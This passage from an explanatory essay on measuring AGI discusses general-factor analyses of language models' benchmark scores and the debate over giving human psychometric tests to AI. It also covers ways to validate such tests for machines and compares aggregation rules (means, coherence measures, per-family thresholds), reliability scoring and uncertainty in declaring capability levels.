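Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they call comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. This doesn't rule out a general factor. The three correlate with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so an analysis that allowed for a general factor might have placed one above them. Their factor model also fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with 29 language models and 27 tasks.

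Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities below the general factor, in line with CHC theory, but that model didn't give a usable result. Their final model had a general factor and one narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading. None of their 12 tests was spatial, which probably made the general factor look stronger. This might matter a lot, because the models tested on the WAIS-IV in 2024 scored high on both verbal and memory tests but near the bottom on visual ones.

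A general factor also describes how models differ, not how good they are. Suppose every model in a sample fails most of the items, but the models that do slightly better in mathematics also do slightly better in history. The sample has a general factor, though no one would call any of these models generally intelligent. Ilić and Gignac cite an earlier proposal by Gignac and a colleague to treat AGI as this pattern of correlations rather than as a level of ability. That is close to how psychologists use "general intelligence", but it isn't what OpenAI or Huang meant when they announced AGI.

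### Why models' scores rise together

Psychologists still disagree about what causes g in people. In AI models the most obvious candidate is scale, since larger models trained on more text with more computing power do better at nearly everything. If scores on two tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with the amount of computing used in training, and the tests have nothing else in common, the scores will have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. The correlation would be the same if both tests had loadings of 0.8 on a shared mental ability. Factor analysis uses only the correlations, so it can't show whether a common factor reflects an ability or the amount of computing used in training.

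Researchers can partly check this by measuring scale. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network. The general score rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters. Size therefore explains part of the pattern. The rest could still reflect another form of scale, such as the amount of text a model trained on, which the number of parameters doesn't measure.

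Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. He built a statistical model in which size influences a set of abilities and the abilities influence the scores. Two factors with 41 and 36 percent of the shared variation replaced the dominant factor, which had 72 percent. But he had also converted the percentage scores to a scale that stretches out differences near the top and bottom. When he used the new scale without including size in the model, he got almost the same result (41 and 37 percent). The new scale therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and the new factors still correlate with size. His results are good evidence that the number of factors depends on how the researcher analyses the data.

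Shared training data could have a similar effect. Most developers train on overlapping collections of web text, so a subject that the web covers well will be easy for all their models. Thousands of models on one public leaderboard also derive from a handful of originals, as Sühr and colleagues note. If 50 developers each make small changes to the same model, the 50 versions provide much less information than 50 unrelated people would. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names, but that doesn't make the remaining 591 independent.

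Developers' training choices also affect how scores correlate. Burnell, Hao and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text, so this training seems to push two of their three factors in opposite directions. A company that trains its models for every well-known benchmark at once will instead make unrelated scores rise together.

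Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation on his five tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 percent among those released from April to September 2024. He suggests that developers had all been relying on larger models and more data, and then began to specialise. The explanation is plausible, but each period has only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for the difference.

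Pooling old models with new ones also enlarges the first component, because the new ones are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the first component's share of the variance across all 19 models fell from 90 to 77 percent. That is still most of the variance, so models released around the same time also differ in overall performance.

Krakauer also claims that models trade abilities off against one another beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component, the remaining correlations between the five tests were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. However, the arithmetic would produce this anyway. All five tests contribute almost equally to the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. What remains has to add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test must be below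 it on others. With five tests that vary about equally, the average correlation will be:

−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

His figure is almost exactly what one would expect without any trade-offs.

A general factor among models is useful to a test builder whatever its cause. It can help estimate how a model would do on a test it hasn't taken, or help shorten an expensive battery. But if the factor comes from training budgets and shared data, it may weaken as soon as developers change their methods. It also gives no reason to think that a high general score reflects the same trait in a model as a high IQ does in a person.

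### The case for dropping human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving human tests to AI systems and to develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the reading doesn't mean what it would for a person.

They argue that psychologists choose and calibrate test items with data from a particular group of people, and a language model doesn't belong to that group. They also argue that the trait a test measures may not carry over to models, because psychologists defined it to describe differences between people, who have bodies and live among other people. If models differ from one another in other ways, a test built around human differences will miss those differences.

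They illustrate this with a personality test. One item asks whether the test-taker is "inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so that trait explained about 36 percent of the variation in answers (0.60²). When they gave GPT-4 the test 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6 percent. On 18 of the 60 items, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

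This evidence is weaker than it looks because a hundred runs of one model are more like one person taking the test a hundred times than like a hundred people. The factors describe how people differ from one another, and there is no reason to expect changes in one person's answers to follow the same pattern. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They chose this approach because treating each model as an individual would require a representative sample of models, and there is no agreement on what that would be.

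Their criticism of easy tests is stronger. Researchers have reported that a model's average personality scores look human, but many careless ways of answering would produce that result. Human averages are near the middle of the scale, and half the items are typically worded in reverse, so a model that always ticks "agree" also ends up near the middle. A good study would test a prediction that is likely to fail if the model lacks the trait.

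Sühr and colleagues also worry that people may trust a chatbot with legal work because a model passed the bar exam. They mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. The bar exam doesn't test for invented cases, presumably because human candidates seldom invent them. A test designed for people can miss a serious weakness in a machine because people don't have it.

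### The case for keeping and adapting them

A claim about AGI compares models with people, so a test built only around the ways models differ from each other can't show whether a model can do what people can do. For example, the AIQ Benchmark's scores can be used to track progress from one Gemini model to the next, but not to tell whether any of them has reached the level of an ordinary adult.

Psychologists also often adapt tests for new groups. When a publisher translates an intelligence test, it tries the items on speakers of the new language, drops those that have become easier or harder than they should be, and collects new norms. Testers could treat a machine as a more extreme case of a new group, but they can't fix everything by rewording items, because a language model's memory would still differ from a human's.

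The two sides are closer than the title *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* suggests. Sühr and colleagues object to transferring a human trait to machines "without substantial evidence" that it applies, so they don't rule out doing so with evidence. They also say that a test of "machine intelligence" should have strong links to signs of intelligence in people, or the name is misleading. Chollet's position is between the two. He would use psychologists' methods of test design but write new items, and would test the ability to gain new skills rather than acquired knowledge.

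A personality questionnaire or a single IQ figure has little value in an AGI suite without measurement invariance. An item that is a useful task in its own right can stay even if machines solve it in an unusual way, as long as the report describes the result only as success at that task. For example, digit span could stay as a test of copying, but it shouldn't count towards a memory score.

### How to validate a human test for machines

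Testing for measurement invariance usually requires a large sample from each group, which isn't possible for one new model. Testers can instead run several smaller checks, each of which could show that the test doesn't measure the same thing in machines as in people.

**Perturbed items.** Testers can change details that shouldn't matter, such as the names in a word problem or the order of the options, and see whether the score changes. Kearns cites several studies in which rewording questions or changing names shifted models' scores considerably. Suppose a model takes 100 items in two versions, with these (invented) results:

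| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 66 | 24 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 6 |

The model gets 90 percent of the original items right and 70 percent of the reworded ones. It got 24 items right only in the original wording and 4 right only in the new wording. If the wording made no difference, those 28 items should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in 5,000. The new wording may be harder, so people should take both versions too, with different people seeing each. If people score the same on both, the original test was measuring something extra in the model, such as familiarity with the published wording.

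Testers should also make changes that ought to affect the score, such as keeping the instruction in view during the email task. If a model's score stays the same, the item isn't testing the model's memory.

**Known-group checks.** A memory test should give lower scores to people with amnesia than to healthy people, while a vocabulary test should hardly separate them. Psychologists have to find such groups, but AI researchers can create them by running the same model with and without access to its earlier notes, and can predict which scores will fall. ARC Prize in effect did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 37 points lower on the games when it couldn't keep its reasoning between moves, so the games evidently measure memory as well as the ability to work out rules.

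Researchers can also create groups through training. Sühr and colleagues suggest giving every model the same extra practice on a type of task before comparing them. If one model's lead over another then disappears, the test was mostly measuring preparation. A lead that remains is better evidence of a difference in ability. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose developers allow further training, so the check is hardest to run on the commercial models that people most want to test.

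If a score reflects a real ability, it should predict success at tasks that aren't in the test better than the model's size or release date does. Kearns tested a version of this by estimating each model's abilities from 18 of his 19 tasks, then using them to predict results on the remaining task for the models that did best on it. The average squared error was 1.2 with his method and 1.5 with a rival method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With size alone it was 3.6, so scores on other tasks seem to carry information that size doesn't.

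That result supports prediction from one short written task to another, but human tests can fail harder checks. Sühr and colleagues cite a study by Jung and colleagues in which models' scores on human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality didn't predict how the models behaved in related tasks. A prejudice questionnaire that doesn't predict a model's prejudiced behaviour is no use for choosing a model, however well it works in people.

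For an AGI suite, testers need to check whether a given score predicts the same performance at work for models as for people. They could give people and a range of models the same reasoning test and the same week-long projects. If people who score 70 on the test finish 60 percent of the projects and models with the same score finish 20 percent, a 70 doesn't mean the same thing for both. The suite could still report the models' scores, but testers would have to use the models' project results, not the people's, to estimate what those scores predict.

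## From separate scores to a verdict

Suppose a suite has passed such checks and gives an AI system a percentile on each of ten abilities: 95, 90, 99, 40, 60, 85, 70, 55, 98 and 45. In Google DeepMind's levels, Competent starts at the 50th percentile. This system is Competent if eight of the ten abilities have to reach that threshold, but not if all ten do, because the 40 and the 45 fall short. More testing won't show which rule is right, but it helps to know how many people would pass each one.

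### How many people would pass

If the ten abilities were independent, a person would have an even chance of being above the median on each one. The chance of being above it on all ten would then be:

0.5^10 = 1 / 1,024

Real abilities correlate, however. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the chance of being above the median on all ten is one in 11, by the calculation used earlier for Burnell and colleagues' median profile. The number of abilities on which someone is above the median is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so three people in 11 are above it on at least eight.

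| Rule | If abilities were independent | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the 10th percentile on all ten | 35% of people | 60% |
| Above the median on at least eight | 5% | 27% |
| Above the median on all ten | 0.1% | 9% |
| Above the 90th percentile on all ten | One person in 10 billion | About one in 600 |

These figures assume that scores follow bell curves and that the correlation is the same for every pair of scores. A correlation of 0.5 is about right for intelligence tests. Abilities such as attention and social cognition may correlate less with the rest, in which case fewer people would pass.

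About nine in ten people would therefore fail a rule that requires the median on every ability. The rule might still be a good standard for AGI, but it is stricter than the level of a typical adult, who reaches the median on about five abilities out of ten. By the same calculation, four in ten people are in the bottom tenth on at least one ability, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

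A reasonable rule for Competent might require at least the median on eight abilities and at least the 10th percentile on the other two. The system above would pass, while one that excelled at nine abilities but couldn't form new memories would fail.

### Averages and their critics

Averaging the scores avoids having to count passes. Percentiles compress differences at the extremes, so it makes more sense to convert each one to standard deviations before averaging. The ten percentiles above have a mean of 74 if averaged directly. After conversion, the mean is 0.89 standard deviations above the human average, which is the 81st percentile for a single ability.

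Even that is too low for the profile as a whole. Few people are far above average on ten abilities at once, so people's averages vary less than their separate scores do. With correlations of 0.5, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.74, which gives:

0.89 / 0.74 ≈ 1.2

That is the 88th percentile. IQ test publishers avoid the problem by norming the total itself, and an AGI suite that reports an average should norm that average.

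*A Definition of AGI* averages scores out of 100 instead of percentiles. GPT-5's ten scores were 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their arithmetic mean is 57. Their geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so the zero for storing memories makes it 0. The minimum is also 0.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Whether that is acceptable depends on how real tasks combine abilities. Suppose a system has nine abilities in full and lacks a tenth entirely. If every task needs just one ability, and tasks are spread evenly across the abilities, the system can do 90 percent of them, which matches its arithmetic mean. If every task needs three abilities, chosen at random, it can do 70 percent. If every task needs all ten, it can do none, which matches its geometric mean of zero. Most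 jobs are probably somewhere in between, and researchers would have to study real work to find out where.

The coherence measure avoids choosing between these means by covering a whole range of them. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ and a number *p*, the generalised mean is:

AGI_p = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, the three means are 50, 30 and 18. The coherence score is the average of AGI_p over every *p* from −1 to 1:

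coherence = ½ ∫ AGI_p d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent. The calculation uses a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the figure in *A Definition of AGI*, but the extra point makes little difference to the result.

The treatment of zeros makes a much bigger difference. To keep the formula from breaking down, the paper replaces a score of zero with one millionth of full marks, so it reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5 instead of 0. If GPT-5 had scored 1 percent for storing memories, its arithmetic mean would have risen by 0.1 points and its coherence score by about 12. No grader can reliably tell 0 from 1 percent on an ability tested with a handful of tasks, so a formula this sensitive near zero is a poor basis for a headline number.

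It is also unclear how finely to apply the formula, since each of the ten scores is itself an average of smaller ones. The paper's appendix shows that taking a weighted geometric mean of these parts instead lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 to 19. Its auditory processing score falls from 60 to almost zero, partly because it scored zero on rhythm and musical judgment. A person who can't keep time would also score near zero for auditory processing, and with a long enough list of abilities, nearly everyone would score zero on at least one.

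As evidence for the measure, the paper notes that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to its scores on ARC-AGI-2 (about 10 to 18 percent, depending on the version), and that GPT-4's 7 percent is close to its 6 percent on a different reasoning benchmark. Two near-matches on different tests are weak support. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private set has since risen from 24 to 91 percent in a year, and there is little reason to think a measure of balance across ten abilities must rise with it.

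The paper acknowledges that no formula can penalise a weakness the suite doesn't test. When it applies the coherence measure to 17 published benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67 percent, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72 percent, but none of those benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything between sessions.

### Should some abilities count for more?

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, keeps the weighted average but argues against giving every ability the same 10 percent. A slow system can still learn and reason, he points out, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on experience. He would weight abilities by how central they are:

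weight = λ*g* + (1 − λ)*s*, with λ between 0.6 and 0.9

Here *g* is the ability's loading on the general factor in people, and *s* is a judgment of how much other abilities depend on that ability. Each is scaled to add up to 1 across the ten abilities. Varying λ shows how much the result depends on trusting the human data.

Reynolds gives one illustrative set of weights: 14 percent for reasoning, 13 each for knowledge and mathematics, 12 each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8 each for visual and auditory processing, 7 each for storing and retrieving long-term memories, and 6 for speed. Applied to the published scores, the different methods give:

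| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Arithmetic mean, Reynolds's weights | 30% | 64% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean, without a floor | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's score is higher under Reynolds's weights than under equal weights. He set out to make a total failure of memory count for more, but his weight for storing memories is only 7 percent, so the failure lowers GPT-5's score less than it did under equal weights. The score rises because he relies mainly on human loadings, which are higher for reasoning and knowledge, the things that language models do best. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point and says that human correlations are a limited substitute for experiments. He would eventually add a term based on how impairing or improving one of an AI system's abilities affects the others. Those experiments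 could well justify a much larger weight for memory.

Until someone does them, there is a good case for equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to prioritise breadth, which fits a definition of AGI that is mostly about breadth. Equal weights are also harder to manipulate, because if the weights are open to argument, a company whose model reasons well will argue for a higher weight on reasoning. Reynolds replies that equal weighting isn't neutral, since it amounts to a strong claim that all the abilities matter equally. He's right, but a simple claim that everyone can see may be better than a complicated one with little evidence.

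The choice between equal weights and Reynolds's weights would hardly matter for people. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5 and the scores are equally spread out, the two totals would correlate at more than 0.99. The choice matters for machines because their scores are so uneven across abilities. Reynolds recommends publishing both totals, with the range of results for different values of λ, so that readers can see when the outcome depends on the weights.

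### A threshold for every family

Another approach sets separate thresholds instead of computing a total. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction. A system reaches a level only if it meets that level's threshold in every family. Its score for a family is its worst result on any of the family's test batteries, and that score must stay above the threshold when testers change the mix of tasks within set limits.

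The thresholds can differ between families, so a suite could require the median for reasoning and only the 10th percentile for music. This avoids much of the difficulty of requiring the same percentile on everything.

However, if a system is scored by its worst result, adding batteries will tend to lower its score even when the new ones are no harder. Suppose a system's true score is 60 on every battery in a family, and each measured score has a standard error of 4. Its worst result will average about 55 with five batteries and about 53 with twenty. Testers could avoid this by pooling batteries that measure the same thing and taking the worst result only across those that clearly differ.

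Chojecki doesn't set numerical thresholds for the scheme or apply it to any system. His highest level, which he labels AGI, requires sustained self-improvement without human help, so a system could match people at every cognitive task and still not reach it.

Chojecki treats the list of family scores as primary and any total as optional. Test designers could go further and publish only this profile of scores. Burnell and colleagues' cognitive profiles are already useful without a total, because a hospital and a games studio need different abilities and can each apply their own rule. Without a total, companies also have no single number to train for. Even *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* acknowledges that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

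People will still ask whether the system is AGI. If the suite has no rule for deciding, a company can look at the profile and then choose a rule that suits it. Publishing the full profile with a rule fixed before the test gives people an answer and stops the company from choosing the rule after seeing the results. Anyone who dislikes the rule can apply another to the same ten scores.

### Being right every time

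A profile of single scores can still hide how erratic a system is. Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, to expose this. It has 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 basic skills such as counting objects and following instructions. The prompts in a family pose the same underlying problem with different wording, objects or layout.

A model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four for each prompt, but *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the testers sampled each prompt six times. The usual way to use the extra attempts is to calculate the share of possible sets of four that contain no error. If a model gets a prompt right five times out of six, 5 of the 15 possible sets have no error, so it would count as passing that prompt one-third of the time.

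On single attempts, the top five of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. When every answer in a family had to be right, they averaged 85.8 percent, from 80.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent and the weakest model 18.6. Given four tries, the top five could solve every family, so their failures came from inconsistency, not inability.

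The errors aren't spread evenly. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single attempts. If each answer had that chance independently of the others, the share of families with 16 right answers would be:

0.978^16 ≈ 70 percent

The actual figure of 92.4 percent means that Astra's mistakes are concentrated in a few families, where it gets roughly three in ten answers wrong, and that it is almost perfectly consistent elsewhere. Concentrated mistakes are better for a user than random ones, because the user can find the weak families and avoid them.

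Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models available in mid-2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so models would score higher on a random sample of simple questions.

The human scores come from single attempts, so they can't be turned into percentiles under the all-correct rule. A suite that applied the rule only to machines could rate a machine below Competent for lapses that most people also have.

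Sixteen right answers in a row are limited evidence that a system is reliable on any one family of tasks, because a model with an 83 percent chance of success on each attempt would get that result about one time in 20. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system succeeds at least 99 percent of the time on one family, testers would need 299 successes without a failure. They could reserve that much testing for tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences.

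Reynolds raises the related problem of whether abilities last. He imagines a model that scores 70 percent on reasoning and 30 percent on similar problems a day later. The example isn't very realistic for current models. Their networks don't change between sessions unless their makers update them, so they should do about equally well on both days. Retesting after a delay makes more sense for things the model learned during the test, and Reynolds proposes a separate score for that.

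He also proposes an index of whether a profile keeps its shape under changed conditions, such as delays or the loss of a tool. The index is based on the correlation between the old and new scores, so it doesn't measure changes in their overall level. If every score fell by half, the index would still show perfect stability. A suite should also report how far each score drops.

### Declaring a level from uncertain scores

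Rojas reports how *Humanity's First Exam* calculates its margins of error. A computer makes 136 random draws from the exam's 136 families of prompts, with repeats allowed, and calculates the model's score on that selection. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the scores gives a confidence interval. The computer draws whole families because the four prompts in each are so alike that a model tends to get them all right or get several wrong. For GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4 percent, a rough calculation gives an interval from 88 to 97 percent. Treating the 544 prompts as unrelated would make the interval half as wide, which would understate the uncertainty.

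The same uncertainty should carry through to the level. Take the profile at the start of this section and suppose that each percentile comes from a random sample of 100 people. The 95 percent intervals for the four lowest abilities are then:

| Measured percentile | Interval | At or above the median? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 to 50 (just under) | No |
| 45 | 35 to 55 | Can't tell |
| 55 | 45 to 65 | Can't tell |
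| 60 | 50 (just over) to 70 | Yes |

The other six are clearly above the median, bringing the total to seven. Under the eight-of-ten rule, the verdict depends on the two abilities that are not clearly above or below the median. A suite should report such cases as "not determined", a third result alongside "reached" and "not reached". Under the all-ten rule, the verdict is "not reached", because one ability is at the 40th percentile.

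Test designers can also give the level a probability. If the errors are independent and nothing else is known about the system, the chance that at least eight of its ten true percentiles are at or above the median is about 85 percent. "Competent, with a probability of 85 percent" is more informative than "Competent" alone. Designers can estimate this probability by repeating the random draws for people, items and attempts together, applying the rule each time, and reporting how often the system reaches the level.

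If the sample of people were the only source of error, testing about 380 people would be enough to put the whole interval for the 55 above the median. But if the model's variation between runs adds a standard error of 4 points, the interval would still run from 47 to 63 with an unlimited number of people, so the testers would also have to run the model more times.

Strict rules suffer most from noisy scores. Imagine a system whose true percentile is 55 on all ten abilities, and suppose each measured percentile has a standard error of 5 points. It deserves to pass both rules. Each measured score has about an 84 percent chance of landing above the median, so the system would pass the eight-of-ten rule about 80 percent of the time, but the all-ten rule only:

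0.84^10 ≈ 17 percent

A suite that requires every ability to reach a threshold must therefore measure each one more precisely than a suite that averages the scores, because many of the errors cancel out in an average.
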